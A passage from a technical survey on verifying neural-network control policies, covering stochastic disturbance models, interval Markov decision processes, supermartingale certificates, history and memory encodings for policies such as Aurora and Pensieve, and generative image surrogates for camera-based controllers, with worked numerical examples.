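| One uniform push, repeated | 0.0139 |
| Independent, either −0.6 or 0.6 with equal chance | 0.25 |

The set model covers all three rows without distinguishing between them. Likewise, the earlier proof for pushes of up to 0.5 metres holds for any pattern of such pushes.

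Multiplying the answer by a safety factor cannot reliably correct for a false assumption of independence, because correlation can either raise or lower the probability that the robot leaves the path. If one push repeats forever, the robot eventually leaves only if that push is greater than 0.5 metres in size, which has a probability of one in six. If the pushes are independent, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1. Four pushes in a row of nearly 0.6 metres are enough to move it off the path from anywhere, and such a sequence will occur sooner or later.

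### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, which sets no limit on how large a disturbance can be, so worst-case analysis becomes useless. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) observes that under unbounded noise, any bounded safe set is likely to count as unsafe, because a large enough disturbance leads out of it.

A common remedy is to cut the Gaussian off, for instance at three standard deviations, and give the solver the resulting interval. A single draw falls outside this interval with a probability of 0.0027. That seems negligible, but a run of 50 steps has 50 draws, and the probability that at least one falls outside is

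1 − 0.9973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.126

An UNSAT answer therefore leaves out 12.6% of runs. These runs need not end badly, but the proof does not cover them, so the final claim must include their probability:

P(violation) ≤ P(some draw is outside) + P(violation with every draw inside)

UNSAT makes the last term zero, so the probability of a violation within 50 steps is at most 12.6%. If the draws may be correlated, the bound is 50 × 0.0027 = 13.5%, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Each component of the noise needs its own draw at each step, so a drone with random gusts along three axes has 150 draws in 50 steps.

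The interval should be as wide as the proof allows. Suppose the pushes on the robot are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.125 metres. Three standard deviations are 0.375 metres, but the robot stays on the path for any push of up to 0.5 metres, because 0.5|x| + 0.5 ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. The engineer can therefore extend the interval to four standard deviations, or 0.5 metres, which lowers the bound for 50 steps from 12.6% to 0.32%.

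Even this bound is very loose, since a single push just above 0.5 metres rarely takes the robot off the path. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) computes where the system could go without noise and separately bounds how far noise is likely to move it from there, which avoids truncating the noise. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* uses such a bound to shrink the safe set, then checks that the noise-free system stays inside the smaller set.

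Without noise, the robot is at most 0.25 metres from the middle after one step. The push must therefore move it by more than 0.75 metres, or six standard deviations, to cause a violation at that step. Adding the probabilities of a violation at each of the 50 steps gives a total below three in a billion. However, this calculation assumes that the pushes are independent and so can partly cancel. If one Gaussian push repeated throughout the run, the probability would be about 0.006%, more than 20,000 times higher. The sum rule's bound of 0.32% holds in both cases.

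*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) handles all "sub-Gaussian" noise, a class that includes Gaussian noise and any bounded noise with a mean of zero. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) treats linear systems in which a bounded uncertainty also multiplies the state. Its bounds can be tighter than those computed from the noise's covariance alone.

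### When the worst case proves nothing

A disturbance set can be correct and still too pessimistic to be useful. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, give an example with a single state variable:

x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w)

The policy chooses u between −1 and 1 and must bring x into the target, between −2 and −1, without letting x fall below −2. The disturbance w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 4.

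If the disturbances are always the worst possible, the task is impossible from any state outside the target. Even at the edge, x = −1, the strongest action would move the state to −1.02, but a disturbance of 4 brings it back to −0.98, and this can repeat forever. Real noise would almost never repeat this way, and Fontanari and colleagues find that the policy reaches the target with high probability from a large range of states.

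Their method estimates this probability with a neural network. It trains the network to output 1 in the target, 0 in the failure region and, elsewhere, the value of the next state in a simulated run. This requires only a simulator to sample from, not the equations of motion or the noise distribution. However, the result is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

The estimate also requires a definition of success, and the run must end when success is reached. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Fontanari and colleagues trained a version without a definition of success, and it classified every state as unsafe. A small risk that continues forever can make eventual failure certain, as with the delivery robot under independent pushes.

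### Interval Markov decision processes

One way to prove a bound is to divide the states into finitely many cells and bound the probability of moving between them. This gives an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which has a finite set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and lower and upper limits on the probability of each transition.

Suppose the delivery robot starts at 0.5 and receives independent uniform pushes. To leave the path at step two, it must first land in the cell between 0.8 and 0.85, which has a probability of 0.042. Its chance of leaving on the next step ranges from zero at 0.8 to 0.021 at 0.85, so the IMDP assigns the cell's transition to failure the interval [0, 0.021]. The worst-case probability of leaving at step two is therefore 0.042 × 0.021, or about 0.00087, which is twice the true probability. Splitting the cell in half lowers this bound to 0.00065.

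An interval carries the idea of over-approximation over to probabilities. The IMDP is sound if every true transition probability lies within its interval.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) builds IMDPs for random policies. Such a policy gives each action a probability, for example 70% for braking and 30% for accelerating, and then draws an action using those probabilities. The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

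They group the system's states into polyhedra, which serve as the states of the IMDP. For each polyhedron and action, a MILP computes another polyhedron that contains every possible successor. The method then has to bound the probability of each action across the polyhedron. The network's last layer gives each action j a score zⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

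This is not piecewise linear, so the MILP solver bounds the scores instead, with one query for the minimum and one for the maximum of each. The highest possible probability of an action combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others. If two actions have scores in [0, 1] and [2, 3], the probability of the lower-scoring action is at most e/(e + e²) = 0.27 and at least 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. These limits are sound but may be loose, because there may be no single state that produces both scores. (The published formula uses 1 minus the lowest score for the other actions. This appears to be a misprint, as it could make the upper limit too low.)

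To bound the failure probability, a program works backward from the horizon. At each step, it chooses the probabilities that make failure most likely, subject to their lying within the intervals and adding up to 1. Suppose that steering right has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and leads to failure, while steering left leads to a state with a remaining failure probability of 0.05. The worst case is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The program also assumes that the system is in the worst part of a polyhedron.

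This gives a true upper bound because the policy's actual probabilities are always among the adversary's options. (Bacci and Parker's proof instead lets the adversary take the top of every interval at once, and these values can add up to more than 1. Using the actual probabilities repairs the proof.)

If an action's probability varies too much within a polyhedron, the method splits the polyhedron. It samples 1,000 states and looks for the cut that best separates states where the action is likely from states where it is unlikely, scoring cuts by cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The sample affects only where the cut is made. The MILP still computes the final limits, so an unlucky sample cannot make them unsound.

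The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means reusing an earlier polyhedron when it contains the new one, which saves time but loses precision. Octagons are rectangles with extra diagonal sides.

| Problem | Steps | Shape | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangle | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangle | No | 0.006 | 91 |
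| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagon | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | Rectangle | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | Octagon | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangle | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

All three rows for the bouncing ball use the same policy and starting region, and the octagons prove that the policy never fails within 20 steps. The bound of 0.63 therefore comes entirely from the coarseness of the model. The figures for cruise control and the pendulum may likewise be far above the true probabilities. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the horizons were typically the longest the method could handle in three hours.

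IMDPs can also represent random environments. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that random motion can send the same state and action to several cells, so each transition needs a probability. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds IMDPs for nonlinear motion with added noise. If the noise distribution is unknown, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) can estimate the intervals from sampled runs, but the intervals then hold only with a certain confidence level.

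### Supermartingale certificates

The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, recommends using certificates to avoid this problem. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties imply the desired result, so there is no need to build a finite model.

For random systems, the certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next, such as a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, since a higher chance would make the expected amount exceed $1.

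Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use this idea to prove that a system reaches a target before any unsafe state with a probability of at least ρ. The certificate V is never negative and must satisfy three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
2. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
3. Outside the target, wherever V(x) is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

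The system can reach an unsafe state only if V grows from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ), which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ. The steady expected decrease in V also prevents the system from running forever without reaching the target.

For the delivery robot with uniform pushes of up to 0.6 metres, V(x) = 4x² is such a certificate. It is at most 1 for |x| ≤ 0.5 and at least 4 off the path, so ρ = 0.75. A uniform push on [−0.6, 0.6] has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.12, so the expected value of V after one step is

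4(0.25x² + 0.12) = x² + 0.48

This is lower than 4x² by at least 0.127 whenever |x| ≥ 0.45. The robot therefore has at least a 75% probability of coming within 0.45 metres of the middle before it leaves the path. The true probability is about 99.8%, so a better function could give a much higher bound. The proof has no horizon and needs no unrolling, but it assumes that each push has the same mean and variance whatever happened before.

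Badings and colleagues train a neural network to serve as V. A verifier must then prove the three conditions for every state, and the expected decrease is the hardest to check. The verifier divides the states into small cells and the noise into ranges. At the centre of each cell, it multiplies the probability of each noise range by an upper bound on the next value of V within that range, then adds the results to get an upper bound on the expected value. To cover the rest of the cell, it subtracts a margin from the lower bound on V, based on the size of the cell and the steepness of V, the policy and the equations of motion. If the upper bound on the expected value is still below this reduced lower bound, the condition holds throughout the cell.

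High probabilities make this difficult, because to prove a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe states. Such a steep function needs very small cells. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter bounds on steepness, they proved a probability of 99.9999% on four problems with two state variables, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. On a problem with four variables, they proved 99.99% in up to 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

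The method assumes bounded noise, so anyone who truncates a Gaussian to use it must still account for the probability of the missing tail. Training changes the policy as well as the certificate, so the proof applies to the final network, not the one the engineer supplied.

Ordinary training might also produce a certificate with little extra work. Reinforcement learning often estimates a value function, the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, this function can be converted into a certificate if the policy satisfies its specification with probability 1. A verifier still has to check the result, and the paper's experiments cover only a small grid world with finitely many states.

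### Justifying the distribution

A disturbance set needs a justified limit, while a probabilistic model needs a justified distribution, including the probabilities of rare values and the dependence between steps. Evidence about rare values is hard to collect. To support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three million independent runs without a failure. Marzari and colleagues list both rare events and mismatched environment models among the field's open problems.

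A distribution that is accurate for one policy may also be wrong for another. Fontanari and colleagues used their network to decide when Hopper should switch from a fast policy to a more cautious one, aiming for a 99% chance of success. With the noise level used in training, the robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 90.8% without switching. With noise a third stronger, the figures were 91.0% and 83.1%. Switching missed the target even at the original noise level, which Fontanari and colleagues attribute to the fast policy visiting different states from those in the training data.

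Engineers can combine the two treatments by using probabilities where they can justify them and a set for the rest. With wind, for example, a set could cover the steady part, which is unknown but fixed during a run, and probabilities could describe the independent gusts. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, handle such cases by adding the unknown constant to the state. The certificate must then satisfy its conditions for every value of the constant.

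For the delivery robot, let each push be c + g, where g is uniform on [−0.6, 0.6] as before and c is a steady push of up to 0.05 metres in either direction. The expected value of 4x² after one step becomes (x + 2c)² + 0.48. This is at least 0.027 below 4x² when |x| ≥ 0.45, so the 75% guarantee holds for every allowed c. The proof covers this form of correlation between pushes without assuming how likely each value of c is.

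Mallik and Žikelić tested their method on random walks with polynomial equations. One version searches for a strategy that may use the value of the constant, so finding such a strategy does not show that a deployed policy is safe if that policy cannot measure the steady wind.

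## Observation histories, stacked frames and memory

The delivery robot's policy receives the robot's exact position, which is all it needs to choose a correction. Many policies receive only part of the state. For example, a program that sends data over the Internet can only measure what happened to the data it has already sent, not the capacity of the slowest link on the route or the traffic from other senders on that link. A single delay of 60 milliseconds might come from a long route or a growing queue, but delays that rise from 40 to 60 milliseconds suggest a growing queue.

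Designers therefore give such a policy a record of the past. The simplest record is a window of the last few observations, which the network receives together. With camera images, engineers call this frame stacking. A recurrent network instead keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Either kind of record becomes part of the state in the transition relation, and the query must include constraints that keep the record at each step consistent with the one before.

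### Shift constraints

Suppose that the window holds L observations, ordered from oldest to newest. At each step the oldest drops out, every other observation moves one place, and a new one arrives. If s[i] is the observation in place i now and s'[i] is the one in place i at the next step, then

s'[i] = s[i + 1]  for i = 1, …, L − 1

and only s'[L] is new. These equations are the shift constraints. They are linear and add no cases for the solver to consider.

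If each observation has d features, k decisions have kLd inputs in total. Each of the k − 1 transitions determines (L − 1)d of them, which leaves

kLd − (k − 1)(L − 1)d = (L + k − 1)d

free inputs. Aurora, the Internet traffic controller, has a window of 10 steps with three features each. Over eight decisions, the solver could choose 240 inputs freely without the shift constraints. With them, it can choose only 51: the 30 in the first window and three new ones at each of the seven transitions.

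The constraints exclude no real behavior as long as the deployed software fills the window in the same way as the model. Leaving them out would also be sound, but the policy could then receive a history that shows heavy packet loss at one step and a history that omits it at the next.

This looseness can make a true property impossible to prove. Eliyahu and colleagues found a history of heavy, fluctuating packet loss in which Aurora keeps its sending rate unchanged. Without shift constraints, the solver could repeat this history at every step, producing a run of any length in which Aurora never slows down. Shift constraints prevent this because a history can stay the same from one step to the next only if all ten of its entries are equal.

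Amir and colleagues used the constraints in a query that can start from any state, so an UNSAT answer covers runs of any length. In about 4.5 hours, they proved that Aurora lowers its sending rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions, as long as it sends data at least twice as fast as the data arrives and delays stay near their minimum.

They also report a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate when conditions stay excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues found a conflicting run in which the rate keeps falling, so the two groups must have used different trained networks or different limits for "excellent".

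Shift constraints are especially strong in a search for endless loops. In a loop of two states, the whole window must alternate between two observations, so only six of Aurora's inputs are free.

### Three published encodings

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL and used it to encode Aurora, the video policy Pensieve, and DeepRM, which decides when to start jobs on a computing cluster. The table summarises the rules they list for each.

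| System | Exact | Left free | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The shift of all three histories | The newest delay and loss statistics | Link capacity and the effect of the sending rate |
| Pensieve | The shift of both histories, the number of segments left, the last quality chosen | The newest download time and the amount of stored video | A rule for the amount of stored video |
| DeepRM | The removal of a started job and the resources it takes | Nothing | The arrival of new jobs |

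Aurora's three features are the change in delay, the ratio of the current delay to the lowest so far, and the ratio of the sending rate to the arrival rate. The listed rules also make the policy's output determine the sending rate in the newest entry, but none of the features is a sending rate. The new loss statistics can't be computed from the rate without the link's capacity, which the query does not contain. The solver can therefore choose statistics in which packet loss disappears just after the policy has raised its rate. This is sound because the statistics it can choose from include whatever a real network would produce.

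Allowing any initial history is sound for the same reason, but it admits histories that no network could produce, and a counterexample that starts from one of these is spurious. For example, a history could show delay rising during all ten intervals while the ratio of current to lowest delay keeps falling.

Pensieve downloads video in four-second segments and chooses one of six quality levels for each. Its 25 inputs include the download times and throughputs of the last eight segments. Here the initial states are precise: the player has downloaded one segment at the second-lowest quality, and the rest of the history is zero. What the rules omit is the buffer, the video that the player has stored but not yet shown. If b is the number of seconds in the buffer and the next segment takes D seconds to download, then below the maximum buffer size

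b' = max(b − D, 0) + 4

This rule is piecewise linear, so the solver could have handled it. Leaving it out does not affect one of the two properties that Eliyahu and colleagues checked. On a slow connection, where every download takes more than four seconds, a four-second buffer empties during each download and returns to four seconds, the value assumed in their query, when the segment arrives.

On a fast connection, the real buffer can only grow until it is full, but the encoding also lets it shrink. The reported runs in which Pensieve stays at the lowest quality despite fast downloads may therefore depend on buffer levels that would not occur in a real player.

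Taken literally, DeepRM's rules have the opposite fault and make the encoding too narrow. They require the job queue to stay the same when the policy waits, although new jobs can arrive on a real cluster at any time. An UNSAT answer over several steps would therefore not carry over to the cluster.

The published results avoid the problem because they concern single decisions. For three of their four properties, Eliyahu and colleagues needed only one state to show a violation. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. This holds for any pattern of arrivals, and it means the policy tries to start jobs even when no resources are free.

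### Inputs that depend on each other

Some inputs within a single observation are also linked. For each segment that Pensieve downloads, throughput multiplied by download time equals its size. This constraint is nonlinear if throughput and download time are both unknown. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided it by holding one of the two fixed, and they advise designers not to give a network such redundant inputs.

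Amir and colleagues did the same when they proved that Pensieve does not choose the highest quality on a slow connection. In each query, they set all eight download times to the same number and computed the throughputs from it. They repeated this for 111 values, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. They left only the number of remaining segments free. The proof therefore does not cover a download time of 4.05 seconds, or a history in which some segments took five seconds and others nine.

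An enclosure could fill these gaps. Take a segment of 1.2 megabits, which is four seconds of video at Pensieve's lowest rate of 300 kilobits per second. Its throughput r, in megabits per second, is 1.2/D. This curve is convex, so a secant and a slightly lowered tangent enclose it for D between 4 and 5:

0.532 − 0.0593D ≤ r ≤ 0.54 − 0.06D

The two lines are less than 2% apart. With such a pair for each past segment, one query would cover every combination of download times between four and five seconds. The query would need a separate pair for each possible segment size.

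Dethise and colleagues point out that limits inferred from training data can miss constraints involving several inputs, which users must then write by hand. To do so, users first have to notice that the inputs are linked.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, criticise whiRL and similar tools for checking properties only around fixed input values. Their tool, diffRL, covers whole ranges by comparing a policy's responses to two related inputs. One of its tests raises a single input value and keeps the others the same. If this test raised Pensieve's throughput, the throughput would no longer be consistent with the download time unless the segment size changed too, so the test could raise false alarms.

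### Recurrent networks

A simple recurrent layer computes its new memory h' from the current observation o and its old memory h:

h' = ReLU(Wo + Vh + b)

where W and V are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. The policy then computes its action from h'. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, treat the pair (x, h) as the state of the whole system, where x is the state of the environment. A transition must update both parts, and the query's initial states must include the initial memory, which is usually zero.

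A window drops each observation after L steps, but a memory can keep an observation's effect indefinitely. This matters when a query starts in the middle of a run. The engineer can allow every starting window within known sensor limits, but the memory may have no known limits, and allowing any starting value would include many that the network never reaches.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues were the first to verify a recurrent policy together with its environment, in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). They unroll the recurrent network into a feedforward network that reads a fixed-length sequence of observations, and prove that the two give the same output for every sequence of that length. If each decision has its own unrolled network, ten decisions need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layer.

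In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) instead define the memory at each step in terms of the previous step's memory, so ten decisions need only ten copies. The 2025 method adds a step that quickly calculates bounds to determine whether some ReLUs are active or inactive before the MILP solver starts.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind. The lander's policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The query is whether the lander's tilt is below 6 degrees after a given number of steps. Times are in seconds, and the dash means the method gave no answer within 10,000 seconds.

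| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Step-by-step memory (2023) | With quick bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | Less than 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | – | 1,392 | 396 |

The lander's equations are nonlinear, and Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise-linear approximations, which are sound only if they are true enclosures.

The quick bounds soon become too loose to prove anything alone, because any looseness enters the memory and the next step adds to it. In an example from the same paper, the inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, and a memory z starts at 0:

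z' = ReLU(ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b) + z)

Bounding each term separately gives an upper bound of 1 on the first and a lower bound of 0 on the second, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. But b − a never exceeds a + b, so z stays at 0. A MILP solver finds this because it uses the same a and b in both terms.

### Bounding memory without unrolling

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids copying the network. It replaces the memory with an extra input and restricts that input with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every step.

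Their example has one memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network reads an input x between −3 and 3 and outputs

v = ReLU(m + x)

which becomes the memory for the next step. The question is whether v can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling would need five copies of the network. Jacoby and colleagues use one copy, with the step number t as another input, and propose the invariant

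m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The solver checks the invariant first. At step 1, m = 0 and the limit is 0, so the invariant holds. For later steps, the solver searches for values that satisfy the invariant at step t and break it at step t + 1, which would require v > 3t. Since v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, the solver returns UNSAT.

The solver can now use the invariant to check the property by searching for a t from 1 to 5, an x from −3 to 3 and an m allowed by the invariant that together give v ≥ 16. The largest possible v is 12 + 3 = 15, so the answer is again UNSAT and the property holds for all five steps. A SAT answer could be spurious, because the invariant may allow memory values that the network never reaches.

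The tool finds the slope of 3 by binary search. With a slope of 2, the invariant fails at step 1, because an input of 3 gives a memory of 3, which is above the limit of 2. With a slope of 4, the invariant holds but is too loose to prove the property, because it allows v = 16 + 3 = 19. Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 works.

When a layer has several memory values, their limits depend on each other. In another example, the first value grows by the second minus the input. Its limit of 8(t − 1) holds if the second value stays at 0. If the second can grow to 3(t − 1), the first can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 after the third step, above its limit of 24. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a MILP solver to choose all the slopes in a layer together.

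The method was tested on networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. On a small network run for 180 steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks with about 220 neurons each, it proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties and left 931 undecided. It proved fewer properties on longer sequences, because the linear limits on the memory values keep widening while the range of the real values usually does not.

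These experiments have no environment that responds to the network. Each input can vary by 0.01 around a fixed recording. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most verification of recurrent networks is still of this kind. The limits on a policy's input depend on where its actions have taken the system, so the proof must also show that the system stays within those limits.

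Hosseini and Lomuscio propose a way to do this for a safe set of environment states. They compute every action the policy could take after any sequence of observations from that set, and check that none of these actions leads out of the set. The check is sound but discards the link between state and action. It would fail even for the delivery robot in still air, because it would pair the position x = 1 with the correction u = 1.

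Hosseini and colleagues keep the environment and the memory linked by searching for an invariant over both. For one policy that balances a pole on a simulated cart, they found such invariants within seconds, proving that the pole in their model never falls. For another policy, two of four queries timed out.

### Unknowns that last for a whole run

A link's capacity, a vehicle's mass and a steady wind are unknown to the policy but may stay constant throughout a run. The query can represent such an unknown with a new variable at each step or with one variable shared across all steps.

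Suppose a link can carry C megabits per second, where C is between 8 and 12. In the first second, a simple policy sends 12 megabits and counts how many arrive, which is C. In the next second, it sends that many. The query is whether the policy loses any data in the second step. If both steps share one variable for C, the amount sent equals the capacity, so the answer is UNSAT. If each step has its own variable, the solver can choose 12 for the first and 8 for the second, and the policy loses four megabits.

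The history provides past observations as evidence about the present. Separate variables are sound, but they make those observations useless as evidence, so proving that a policy adapts to its link may require a shared variable.

The false loss of four megabits returns if the verifier computes a box between the two steps, because the box does not record that the number of megabits received equals the capacity. The verifier can either keep both steps in one symbolic query or split the range of C. With four ranges, each one megabit wide, the false loss is at most one megabit.

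If the query starts in the middle of a run, the shared variable must also agree with the observations already in the window. Otherwise, the solver can combine a capacity of 8 megabits per second with a history in which 12 megabits arrived every second. Enforcing this agreement in Aurora's encoding would mean adding the capacity and the sending rate as variables and enclosing the ratio between the sending and arrival rates.

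A shared variable is sound only if the quantity really is constant over the horizon. Changes in routes or traffic can alter the capacity available to a sender, and a query with a single C leaves out those runs. A compromise is to let the capacity drift:

C' = C + e,  −0.5 ≤ e ≤ 0.5

In the example, the policy can then lose at most half a megabit in the second step. The engineers have to justify the limit on e as they would any disturbance set.

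## Models of what a camera shows the policy

A camera gives the policy hundreds or thousands of pixel values, while a window of download times holds a few numbers with known meanings. For a camera, the query must constrain which images can occur in each state.

No known equation maps the state of a system to the image its camera produces. An image of a road depends on the car's position, but also on the weather, the light and everything else in view. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Nobody knows how to write this condition as a formula over pixels, although people understand it. Leaving the pixels unconstrained would be sound but useless, because the solver could choose an image of an empty road when there is an obstacle ahead.

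### Putting an image generator in the query

A perception surrogate is a trained network g that stands in for the camera during verification. It turns the state x and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, into an image. The latent variables account for differences between images of the same state. One step of the query is then

```
o = g(x, z),  z in Z      (image)
u = N(o)                  (action)
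x' = f(x, u)              (motion)
```

where N is the policy, f is the equation of motion and Z is the allowed range of the latent variables. The solver picks z just as it picks a push on the delivery robot. Since g and N are both networks, they form one larger network whose inputs are x and z, so the verifier no longer has to search over every pixel. A query over k steps needs k copies of both networks.

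Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The state consists of the distance p from the runway's centreline and the heading error θ. With steps of 0.05 seconds,

p' = p + 0.25 sin θ

θ' = θ + 0.05 tan φ

A network estimates p and θ from the image as p̂ and θ̂, and a fixed rule computes the steering angle φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

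Their surrogate is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive the state. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's layers, so they trained a plain ReLU network to imitate it. When this network is joined to the policy, the combined network has four inputs (two latent variables and two state variables) instead of 128 pixels.

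Dividing the state space into 16,384 cells and bounding the steering angle in each gave a proof that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

### The emergency braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues tightened this analysis by putting the motion in the same query as the networks and unrolling several steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the final reachable set shrank from 661 cells to 240.

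They also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Let d be the distance to that vehicle, v the car's speed and u the braking command, between 0 and 1:

d' = d − 0.05v

v' = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

These constants come from the released model. The published formula has 0.0042 and 0.009, which appear to be changes in speed per step, as fractions of 30 m/s. The initial states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. Stopping from 30 m/s takes about 57 metres even at full braking, so roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which no policy could avoid a collision.

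Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, found collisions in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. When they analyzed one step at a time, they proved none safe. A car moving at 0.3 m/s travels 0.015 metres per step, but the method rounds the car's new position outward to whole cells, each 0.6 metres long. The car can therefore appear to advance by a whole cell at every step until it crashes. Unrolling three steps at once makes this rounding less frequent.

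The narrow range of the latent variables weakens the result. The generator has four, each drawn in training from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the query restricts each to ±0.01. A random draw falls within all four limits about four times in a billion, so the proof covers almost none of the variation that the generator learned. Katz and colleagues restricted the range less, from ±1 to ±0.8, which excludes 36% of the draws. They did this because images near the edge of the range had visible flaws.

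### World models

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a given range of them covers. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove these variables in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to produce an image that matches the true one and leads the policy to choose the same action.

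With the same verifier, their reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than a conditional GAN's. On average, 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness came from the image generator and the policy rather than the equations of motion.

If a camera can record two different images of the same state, a surrogate that produces only one image per state must miss at least one of them. Geng and colleagues define their camera as a function of the state alone, which suits simple simulated scenes such as a pole on a cart. On a road, the image changes with the light even if the car does not move.

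*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to latent variables but gives them physical meanings. Its colour model for the braking benchmark has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the scene's geometry, and the sun's altitude changes the scene's appearance.

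They built the model from layers that verifiers can bound well. Batch normalization, for example, only multiplies and adds fixed numbers once training is over. They avoided layer normalization because it divides by a quantity computed from the input, and verifiers bound such divisions loosely. The latent variables enter through the formula

h' = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where h is a value inside the network, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus constants. Akinwande and colleagues enclose the product in this formula with McCormick's bounds.

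The colour model has 28,591 parameters. With pixel values from 0 to 1, its root-mean-square error on held-out frames was 0.118, compared with 0.191 for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters. The comparison may favour the colour model, which was trained on frames from the same simulated town and receives the sun's true altitude. The GAN's training images are unpublished.

The table shows the results on the braking benchmark. A falsified cell contains at least one state that leads to a collision, though other states in it may be safe.

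| Surrogate | Verified by | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete grayscale result uses the earlier GAN, with its latent variables still within ±0.01, so it is evidence for the new verification procedure and not for world models. More than half of the verified cells needed combined forward and backward analysis like FABRIC's. The benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours.

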